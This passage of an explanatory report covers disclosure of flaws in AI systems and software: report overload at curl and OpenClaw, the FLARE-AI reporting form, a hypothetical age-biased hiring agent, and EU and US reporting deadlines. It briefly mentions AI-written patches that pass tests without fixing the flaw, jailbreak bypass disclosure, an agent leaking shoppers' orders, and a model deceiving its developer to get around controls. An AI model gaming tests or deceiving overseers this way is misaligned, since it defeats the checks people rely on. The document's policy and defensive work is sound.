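Proposed fixes work well when skilled people take responsibility for them. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) describes how engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 curl CVEs, and also contributed dozens of code changes. Fixes written by AI alone are less dependable. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from the first half of 2026 on six difficult vulnerabilities and found that few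 of their patches fully succeeded. Some passed the tests without removing the underlying flaw. Even a good patch saves only part of the work, because according to Stenberg the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw.

Of these remedies, paid maintainers and a limit on open reports are the fairest to newcomers. In the example above, checking the extra 15 reports would take 60 hours a week, or one and a half full-time staff. The companies that depend on such software could easily afford that, but a project with no budget couldn't. A limit costs nothing and would rarely hold back first-time reporters, who usually have only one report to send. Curl already limits each contributor to two open code proposals at a time. People can get around a limit by opening more accounts, so it works best against senders who use their own names.

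The team could also reserve five of its 25 weekly checks for first-time reporters, and accept a plain description from people who can't supply proof. Organizations that send many reports can help by slowing down. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy commits the company to aim for a pace that maintainers can handle, but the policy doesn't bind anyone else with a similar model.

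### Whether to keep waiting 90 days

A long private wait makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. If there is a 1% chance each week that someone does, the chance over 13 weeks, roughly 90 days, is 12%. If the weekly chance is 5%, the chance over 13 weeks is 49%, but over two weeks it is only 10%.

The chance that several people will find the same flaw seems to have risen. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws before they were fixed, though some of the increase may come from late bookkeeping. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) links to write-ups of OpenClaw's first serious flaw by two security companies, depthfirst and Ethiack, so two teams may have been studying it at about the same time. Published advisories also help people find more flaws.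 Zhang and colleagues wrote search rules from 229 OpenClaw advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. The rules caught 67% of the later flaws with one scanning program and 75% with another, compared with 22% and 14% for the programs' standard rules. On current code, the rules also raised many alarms that a person would have to sort.

However, a second finder is often another defender, and attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with AI help. According to VulnCheck figures reported in The Next Web, they had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. Publishing before a fix exists would expose users to people who would not have found the flaw themselves. Small teams also need time to write a fix that works, especially when a hurried patch may leave the cause in place.

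Curl now treats serious and minor flaws differently. In October 2026 it received a report of a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021. The team kept the details private and brought its next release forward. A week before the release, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg gave users the release date and the flaw's severity but nothing that would help an attacker, so people who run their own copies could set aside time to update.

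Since 26 October, curl has asked finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start. Over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were rated below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time and doesn't reduce the work per report. He hopes that outsiders will share the work and spot incomplete fixes before a release. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), he explains that anyone can also comment on curl's decisions, so a finder who disagrees with a rating can argue against it publicly.

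OpenClaw should be slower to publish minor flaws, because an outsider could combine three separately rated flaws to take over a computer, whereas a minor bug in curl usually stays minor. Announcing release dates early doesn't carry this risk, and OpenClaw could start doing it straight away. For its private reports, 90 days works better as an upper limit than as a target. The project seems to have taken three days to fix its first serious flaw, and keeping the fix secret for another 87 would not have protected anyone.

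## FLARE-AI: reporting flaws that are not security vulnerabilities

Curl and OpenClaw get too many reports, but a security team knows how to judge most of them. A report that a hiring agent ranks older applicants lower is harder to judge. A team that applies the CVE definition of a vulnerability will close the report, even though many countries ban age discrimination in hiring. The same team might reject a report that an office assistant works out from someone's calendar that they are pregnant and tells their manager, because the assistant read only what it had permission to read. The team might also reject a report that a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Few of the vendors in the Edinburgh study accept such reports.

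### Judging a flaw against a written promise

Outsiders have found such flaws for years, usually without a channel for reporting them. Cattell and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in which ProPublica journalists found racial bias in 2016. They note that developers mostly learn of these problems from the press, lawsuits or social media, after the harm is done.

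Their 2024 proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, replaces the universal definition of a vulnerability with a standard written for each system. The standard is an extended model card, a document in which the developer describes what the system is for and how well it should perform. For example, the developer of an image generator might promise that the people it shows in each profession match the demographics of the United States. The card also lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within the next year.

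A reporter submits sample inputs and the outputs the system should not have produced. The developer checks that the samples show what the reporter claims, then decides whether they breach the card. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data the developer won't show the reporter. After accepting a report, the developer keeps the samples as regression tests.

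Under this scheme, a developer can limit which flaws are reportable by promising little in its model card. Cattell and colleagues note that Meta wrote an extensive card for its Llama 2 model, while Mistral's card for a model meant for building other products was too sparse to judge reports against. They partly close this loophole with a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a general-purpose model for some task, flaws in that task become reportable even if the card never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people are enough.

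They also discuss hiring, where even a fair model will rarely select people in exactly the same proportions as the population. If the card allows no margin for error, every small deviation is a violation. They suggest that the panel might decline to recognise a deviation within industry standards. This is a reasonable test of a model's quality but a poor test of its legality, because a whole industry can be breaking the law.

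Organisers tried out the idea at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel from OLMo's safety programme decided whether each report justified a change to the model's documentation, and paid the people whose reports did. An independent panel mediated disputes, according to Longpre and colleagues. Correcting the documentation fixes a flaw if it stops people relying on the model for something it does badly, but it doesn't fix a breach of the law. Age discrimination by an employer, for example, is still illegal if the model card discloses it.

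*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. MIT News, quoting Wired, lists its three main proposals: standard reports for AI flaws, infrastructure at large AI companies for outsiders who report them, and a system for sharing information about flaws between providers. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) supplies the standard report and attempts the sharing system. The companies would have to build the infrastructure for outside reporters themselves.

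### What twelve reporting systems accept

Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems. OpenAI had two, Anthropic and Google had one each, and the rest belonged to security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Three of the twelve allow anonymous reports, nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients of reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

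| Reporting form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

Three of the four company forms accept only vulnerabilities. The fourth, OpenAI's content form, takes safety incidents but has no provision for sharing or publishing them. The systems with the widest scope are mostly public databases, whose staff can record what the hiring agent did but can't fix the agent.

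Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers in the group used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. Reporters wanted fewer questions than recipients did. The team also renamed the "Policy violations" field "Potential policy violations", because the first label seemed to make reporters admit to wrongdoing. The list of participants includes no employers that use hiring software and no groups that represent job applicants, so the form reflects their needs less well than those of developers and researchers.

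### How the form works

Reporters first answer three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine the type of report and which questions come next.

| | Someone could use it with bad intent | No bad intent involved |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
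| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

This means reporters don't need to know the difference between a vulnerability and an incident, terms that professionals define in several ways. All four types are in scope.

The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the kind of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier does not have to be a name. Reporters who know more can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it appears, the country, and the behaviour they expected.

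The result is a file that both people and software can read, in two formats, JSON and JSON-LD. Both store each answer under a fixed label. JSON-LD also records how the items relate, such as which product a version belongs to and which company the product comes from. A recipient's software can therefore sort the report without anyone retyping it, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the layouts that CERT/CC and others already use.

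In the last step, FLARE-AI uses the reporter's answers to suggest recipients, which can include developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The reporter chooses which of them receive the report, or downloads it and sends it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally by default, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers would want to steal.

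### A hiring agent that ranks older applicants lower

Suppose Company B ranks job applicants with an AI agent that Vendor W built on a large developer's model. A recruiter at an outside agency, who sends candidates to Company B and can see the rankings, notices that people over 50 rarely reach the shortlist. The recruiter invents 20 CVs and writes two versions of each, changing only the dates so that the applicant appears to be about 30 in one and about 58 in the other. The agent ranks the older version lower in 16 of the 20 pairs.

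The recruiter answers "no" to all three opening questions, which makes this a hazard report. The test CVs were invented, but the agent has been ranking real people for months, so the answer about harm is a guess. Only Company B can find out whether any of those people lost an interview because of their age. If triage staff take "hazard" to mean that nobody has been harmed yet, they will give the report too low a priority.

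| Required field | What the recruiter enters | What Company B still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A new email address, without a name | Nothing, as long as the recruiter answers questions |
| System | Vendor W's agent, version and model unknown | Which versions have ranked real applicants |
| Kind of flaw | In free text: ranks people differently by apparent age | What lowers the rank: the dates themselves, or the length of a career |
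| Description | The 20 pairs and their results | Whether real shortlists show the same pattern |
| Impact | Economic; human rights and civil liberties | How many people it affected |
| Time | The date of the tests | When the behaviour began |

The recruiter has to describe the kind of flaw in free text because FLARE-AI takes its list of flaws from OWASP, a software security foundation whose AI lists concentrate on attacks and technical weaknesses. The list of harms suits the recruiter's report better. FLARE-AI also has separate ratings for severity to an individual and to society, which academics requested during the consultation. These ratings can differ when an agent ranks every applicant to a large employer, because each applicant may lose only one interview while a whole age group could be shut out of jobs there.

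If the agent were equally likely to prefer either version, it would rank the older one lower in 16 or more of 20 pairs only about 0.6% of the time. Such a result is good evidence of bias if the recruiter tested only this agent. Someone who tested ten fair agents and reported the worst would have a 6% chance of getting a result at least this bad. Cattell and colleagues warn that a report about bias may be biased in this way, and that outsiders often can't tell. The recruiter should therefore report how many agents and pairs they tried, including those that showed no bias.

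The suggested recipients are a poor match for this case. FLARE-AI was built to notify AI developers, agencies and databases, but Company B, which has the legal duty to its applicants, is an employer. Vendor W may be too small to be on the list, and the recruiter doesn't know who made the model. The form has made the report clearer, but the recruiter still has to download the file and find a contact at Company B, as Carroll and Curry had to do at McDonald's.

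### Material that is illegal to hold

For most flaws, the best evidence is a copy of what the system produced. But if an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing a copy is a crime in many places, and sending it with a report may be another. The company's triage staff would then have the material too. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this, although Google has a separate route for illegal content.

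A reporter who answers "yes" to FLARE-AI's question about such material can't continue with the ordinary form and instead sees which authorities to contact. Child safety experts named two bodies that receive such reports, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. The experts also pointed out that reporters may file the problem under "harms to children" or "human rights" instead of a sexual category, so the team made the warning appear for those categories too.

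They had also recommended letting the reporter send FLARE-AI a report without any of the material, stating only that a certain model carried this risk. Longpre and colleagues describe a system that blocks these reports altogether. Blocking them is safer for reporters, but the developer then depends on the authority to pass on the warning, and the model may keep producing the images in the meantime. A company can reduce the delay by accepting a warning that contains only the product's name, the date and the kind of risk, with attachments switched off. If material arrives anyway, staff should call the company's lawyer before they open, copy or forward it.

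### Use since the release

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released FLARE-AI as a working demo on 1 July 2026 in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Anyone could complete the form and download the report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. FLARE-AI links to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC specialists review the reports they receive and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers. This would be useful for a flaw like Comment and Control, but CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities, so its staff would probably not take on the hiring agent case.

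Neither announcement gives the number of reports filed, and nobody has published a measurement of whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues list measuring this as future work. They also acknowledge that most of the people they consulted were from North America and Europe, and that small developers may find it harder than large ones to connect their systems.

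FLARE-AI could also add to the overload that curl's maintainers face. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more of filling in forms. That work discourages careless reports as well as good ones. If one click sends a mistaken report to 12 companies and each spends two hours on it, they lose 24 hours in total. In the consultation, security researchers worried that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises similar reports. Coordinators could help by checking a shared flaw once on behalf of everyone.

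Other groups are building their own channels. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, introduced SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses across the industry (Antipov, 2026, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*). Unless SAFE and FLARE-AI exchange reports, people who find flaws will have one more place to choose from, which is the problem FLARE-AI was meant to solve. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, called in October for independent incident reporting that covers agents and open models. They mention that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a self-spreading worm. Developers can't withdraw or repair copies of a model that people run on their own computers, so reports need to reach more people than the developer.

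### Shared or separate processes

Researchers disagree about whether AI flaws need their own process. Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, argued that they don't, because AI models are software and disclosure policies should cover them by default. But people had long treated AI as outside the existing rules and might not realise that a policy included it, so Dempsey suggested mentioning AI explicitly for the time being. CISA, for example, could state that its directive on disclosure covered AI systems.

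Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that adapting existing processes is "doomed to fail". Security databases such as CVE mostly describe software that anyone can inspect, whereas companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders often can't verify a reported attack. Many attacks also work on almost any model, which makes it unclear who should be responsible for the problem. Bieringer and colleagues are just as critical of forms designed for AI harms. The OECD's common format has 29 fields but none covers the attacker, so a recipient can't judge whether publishing the report would help other attackers. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee AI security reporting.

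CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of LeftoverLocals, Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE, and both flaws got fixes through ordinary channels, so "doomed" is too strong. FLARE-AI also addresses the complaint about missing fields, since reporters who say someone could misuse a flaw then get questions about the attacker. Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote the paper, went on to work on FLARE-AI, which sends reports into the existing security system.

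The two sides also disagree less than it seems, because both are writing about attacks. Even if Dempsey's proposal succeeded completely, the recruiter could still have nowhere to report the hiring agent's flaw. The case for a wider process rests on flaws like that one, which differ from security vulnerabilities mainly in who can judge the report and how long it should be kept secret.

Secrecy protects people from attackers who have yet to learn of a weakness, but the hiring agent may be turning people away every day without any attacker. The evaluation nonprofit Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) makes this distinction. Transluce generally tells developers about security vulnerabilities first and, for systems already in public use, waits no more than 60 days before publishing unless both sides agree to extend. For behavioural flaws such as manipulation or hate speech, it decides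 case by case whether to give advance notice, considering whether a fix is feasible and whether publicity would help customers choose safer products without helping malicious actors. By that reasoning, Company B should get a short period to check the recruiter's figures and stop using the ranking, but not 90 days before the flaw is made public.

In their joint post of September 2025, *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute start from the security disclosure process and consider how far it can help with safeguard bypasses, such as jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed bounties and disclosure programmes for them. They recommended a clear scope, an internal review before launch so that outsiders don't spend time on known weaknesses, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce.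 They also warned that triage could be expensive and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* relays that developers need mature security management before starting a programme, or they may mishandle the reports.

The two agencies left several questions open, including how to rate the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model is used. The same question arises for bias. A model that slightly prefers younger people may do little harm when it writes stories but a lot when it ranks applicants, and the developer may not know how a customer uses it.

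For most organisations, the best arrangement is probably a single inbox shared by different kinds of experts. With two inboxes, reporters would have to classify the flaw before sending it, and they are often the least able to do so. After an initial review, a security engineer can handle reports about leaks and injections, while someone who understands employment law handles those about the hiring agent.

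### What Company B needs besides a form

Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not compliance. It doesn't format reports for the EU AI Office or any other regulator, although some recipients have their own ways of forwarding reports to the authorities. If the law requires Company B to report an incident, someone at the company must recognise the obligation and write the report.

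That person should be a named lawyer with the authority to suspend the ranking and preserve the records of past shortlists. Company B can copy Company A's triage rules for calling counsel, but it has to add discrimination as a reason to call and make sure its counsel knows employment law. A data breach specialist could easily send back a report that involves no leaked data.

The lawyer then needs a written standard to settle the argument over the 16 pairs. Company B could decide in advance to test 400 pairs of CVs, and to treat the agent as faulty if it ranks the older version lower in fewer than 45% or more than 55% of them. A fair agent would fail this test about 4% of the time. An agent that ranked the older version lower 60% of the time would pass only about 2% of the time. With 20 pairs and limits that produce about the same rate of false alarms, that biased agent would pass 87% of the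 time, so a small retest that finds nothing is no reason to close the report. Passing the larger test doesn't prove compliance either, because it covers only the dates on a CV. The agent might still disadvantage older people through something else, such as a preference for recent qualifications. Company B therefore also has to compare its real shortlists with its real applicants, using whatever measure the law prescribes.

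The recruiter also needs protection. HackerOne told the British government in its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) that robust protection for good-faith researchers was essential. HackerOne earns money from disclosure programmes, but it has a point, and companies have their own reason to protect researchers. Transluce warns that it may give no advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against researchers, so those developers could first learn of a flaw from the newspapers.

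An ordinary safe harbour would protect the recruiter from a lawsuit, but their bigger risk is that Company B will stop using the agency. Company B should therefore promise in its disclosure policy not to penalise suppliers, staff or applicants who report a problem in good faith. Anonymous reporting is not enough to protect the recruiter, because Company B will check the report by looking up the 20 pairs in its logs, which will show whose account submitted them.

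## European and US law: when a report starts a legal deadline

A report about an AI agent may start a legal deadline for the company that receives it to tell the authorities, sometimes within 24 hours, even if the sender never thought of this. The company's records of how it handled the report can later help show whether it obeyed the law. Some laws also require a company to have a disclosure process before any report arrives.

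### Laws that require a disclosure process

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must "put in place and enforce" a coordinated disclosure policy and provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities. They must fix vulnerabilities without delay and, once an update is available, publish what was wrong, how serious it was and what users should do. A manufacturer with good reason can withhold these details until users have had a chance to install the update, but it can't stay silent indefinitely the way the vendors did after Comment and Control.

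Users must be able to reach the manufacturer through a single point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools, so an AI agent can't handle all the messages alone. If a vulnerability is in another supplier's component, the manufacturer must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written.

An outside report can also reveal that a product breaks the Act's other requirements. For example, the Act allows a product to process only the data it needs for its purpose, so a report that an invoicing agent reads its user's whole mailbox could raise a legal question even if nobody has attacked the agent. A manufacturer that knows, or has reason to believe, that its product falls short must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it. A well-documented report can give the manufacturer reason to believe this, whatever status the triage team gives the report. Fines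 go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties fall on manufacturers. Company A uses VibeCoder but doesn't sell it, so the Act wouldn't require it to have a disclosure policy. If Company A sold the agent under its own name, it would count as the manufacturer even though Vendor V built it, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains.

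A European standard places more demands on companies that only deploy AI. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) calls for a clear and accessible disclosure policy from both developers and deployers, which it calls "system operators". HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026) presents such standards as a shift from a single check before release to continuous disclosure and testing. HackerOne sells those services, but the approach suits agents because their behaviour can change with every model update.

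The standard is as voluntary as Singapore's control, although it is worded as a set of obligations. A European standard gives a company a legal presumption of compliance with a law only after the EU has formally linked the standard to that law. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, lists no directive or regulation. A customer can still make the standard binding by writing it into a contract.

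The United States has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has treated poor handling of outside reports as part of a company's failure to provide reasonable security. In 2013 it brought a case against the phone maker HTC. Some of HTC's pre-installed apps would use their own permissions to carry out requests from any other app, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem, which AI agents now have too. The FTC's complaint also alleged that HTC had no process for receiving reports from researchers and the public, and so was slower to correct flaws.

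The FTC's 2016 case against ASUS concerned home routers. In February 2014, months after researchers had publicly described weaknesses in the routers, attackers got into storage devices that more than 12,900 customers had connected to them. The FTC alleged that ASUS had no adequate process for handling such reports and didn't check the rest of its software for the same mistake.

Both companies settled and accepted independent security assessments for 20 years. The settlements bind only those companies, and no court ruled on the allegations. The cases show that a US company can get into legal trouble over reports it ignored, even where no statute mentions a disclosure policy. But the complaints also listed many other failings, so lacking an inbox for reports may not be illegal in itself.

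### Installed and hosted agents

Most people use AI agents through a website, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover many of those agents. The Act covers software that customers download, install or otherwise run on their own systems, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance. It usually doesn't cover software that runs on the vendor's servers.

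However, the vendor's servers count as part of an installed product if the vendor designed the software on them, or had it designed, and the product can't perform one of its functions without that software. The table applies these definitions to several kinds of agent, but no court has tested how they apply to agents.

| Product | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A paid agent that customers install, which relies on the vendor's own servers | Yes, including the server functions it needs |
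| The same agent, relying on another company's hosted model | Yes for the agent, probably not for the model |
| VibeCoder, which people use in a browser | Usually not |
| A free open-source agent with no commercial version | Usually not, though a foundation that supports it may have lighter duties |
| A commercial product with an open-source agent inside it | Yes, and its maker must check that the agent doesn't weaken its security |

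The makers of two agents with the same flaw can therefore have different legal duties because only one agent has a desktop program. Microsoft 365 Copilot is hard to classify because people use it both in a browser and inside installed programs such as Word. Microsoft's servers arguably count as part of the installed version, so a flaw like EchoLeak could fall under the Act if attackers exploited it today.

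Hosted services have different rules under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers medium-sized and large cloud providers and many organisations in important sectors. They must report significant incidents to a national authority or response team, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines apply to incidents that disrupt or damage a service or harm other people, so a researcher's report of a flaw that no one has exploited wouldn't normally start them.

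Free software often has no manufacturer in the legal sense. Orrick explains that an individual who offers it free of charge is outside the Act, even with a donation link. A foundation that provides sustained support for software intended for commercial use may count as an "open-source software steward", and the OpenClaw Foundation might qualify. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes stewards among those who must report, to the extent that they take part in development. The Act exempts stewards from fines, which is sensible for projects that already have more reports than they can check.

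### Reporting exploited flaws since September 2026

The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of its other rules. Manufacturers must now report any actively exploited vulnerability they become aware of. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates.

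A manufacturer reports an exploited vulnerability in three steps:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning, which includes the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
- Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do.
- Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the fix and, where known, the attacker.

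Under the Act, the last deadline can run from a mitigation as well as a fix, although the summaries by ENISA and the European Commission mention only a "corrective measure". This matters for agents, which often get a new setting or restriction long before anyone repairs the underlying weakness. A vendor that blocks a leak with a setting on Thursday should count 14 days from Thursday, even if a better fix is months away.

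Reports go through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA. That CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves.

These rules cover products that were already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard adds that they continue to apply after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. The maker of a finished product must report a flaw in a component only if someone has exploited the flaw in that product. Several vendors could therefore have to report an exploited flaw in a shared agent toolkit, while others that use the same toolkit would not.

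The 24 hours start when a manufacturer becomes aware, not simply when it receives a researcher's email. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty. The Commission took this test from existing EU rules on data breaches and security incidents, under which a company should also investigate outside tips promptly. A company that leaves a report unread for two weeks therefore can't safely argue that its deadline never started.

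A researcher who gets no answer can report the flaw directly to a CSIRT or ENISA. If the report concerns an exploited vulnerability, the CSIRT must tell the manufacturer without undue delay. An official notice is much harder to overlook than an email to customer support.

The reporting platform is less than three months old. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that it was live. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide, the platform still has no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, although two of the three deadlines depend on that moment.

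Other parts of the system arrived late. The Commission released its guidance on 27 July, less than seven weeks before reporting began, and the EU's Official Journal published it only on 17 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia* (2026). The guidance is not binding. The first technical standard to support the Act came out the next day, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

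There seem to be no public figures yet on how many reports the platform has received, how many were late or how many concerned AI products. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are due by September 2028. Until then, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the rules have sped up warnings or mainly added paperwork.

### Data breaches and serious AI incidents

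The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both hosted and installed agents. If unauthorised people get access to personal data, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk to the people concerned is high, the controller must tell them too. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

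The test for awareness is reasonable certainty, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. The controller doesn't need all the facts within 72 hours, because it can supply information in stages. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why.

The EU's AI Act concerns harm more than security flaws. The provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and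 the harm before the deadline.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that have their own safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

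Company B's hiring agent belongs to the first group. If Company B operates in the EU, the recruiter's report of age bias starts no AI Act deadline today, although discrimination law already applies. After 2 December 2027, such a report could start the 15-day deadline for Vendor W, and Company B would have to inform Vendor W immediately if it identified a serious incident. Systems already in use before that date have a grace period, which can last until their design changes significantly. Vendor W may therefore have no duty to report for some time after 2 December 2027.

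Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. It also asks developers to make it easier for users and other outsiders to report serious incidents.

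California and New York have passed laws that set reporting deadlines for developers of the most powerful models. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

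Few outside reports about agents will start these American deadlines. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers, for example, the theft of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control over a model that hurts someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so substantially raises catastrophic risk, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, so a red-teamer's report from such a test wouldn't count. EchoLeak wouldn't have counted either. In the US, a leak of customer records usually falls under state breach-notification laws. California's law does require the state to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers.

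### One report and its deadlines

Suppose Vendor X sells a customer-service agent in the EU. Customers install the program, which relies on Vendor X's servers. Company C, a retailer, uses it to answer shoppers' questions, so Company C is the controller of the shoppers' data and Vendor X is the processor.

At 9 am on a Monday, a researcher reports that a message to the agent can make it reveal other shoppers' orders. The researcher tested this with made-up records. Vendor X reproduces the leak on Tuesday morning. At 3 pm on Tuesday, an engineer finds log entries showing that a stranger used the same method 11 days earlier to copy the records of several hundred of Company C's shoppers. Vendor X tells Company C at 5 pm. On Thursday it releases a setting that blocks the leak.

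| Duty | When the organisation counts as aware | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: early warning from Vendor X | Tuesday, 3 pm | Wednesday, 3 pm | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act: fuller notice from Vendor X | Tuesday, 3 pm | Friday, 3 pm | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| Cyber Resilience Act: final report from Vendor X | The deadline depends on the fix | Two weeks after Thursday's setting | National CSIRT and ENISA |
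| Cyber Resilience Act: notice to users from Vendor X | Tuesday, 3 pm | No fixed number of hours | Company C and other affected customers |
| GDPR: processor's notice from Vendor X | Tuesday, 3 pm | Without undue delay | Company C |
| GDPR: breach notice from Company C | Tuesday, 5 pm | Friday, 5 pm | Data protection authority |
| GDPR: notice to individuals from Company C | Tuesday, 5 pm | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | The shoppers |

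Vendor X would be unwise to argue that it became aware only after a full investigation. By Tuesday afternoon, it has enough evidence for reasonable certainty: a working demonstration and logs of a stranger copying real records with the same method. It may not know who the stranger was or how many other customers lost data, but the early warning doesn't require either fact.

On Monday the report showed a vulnerability but no exploitation, so the 24-hour deadline had not started. If the engineer had found the entries at 3 pm on a Friday, the early warning would have been due by 3 pm on Saturday. A security team that works only on weekdays therefore needs someone who can send the warning at the weekend.

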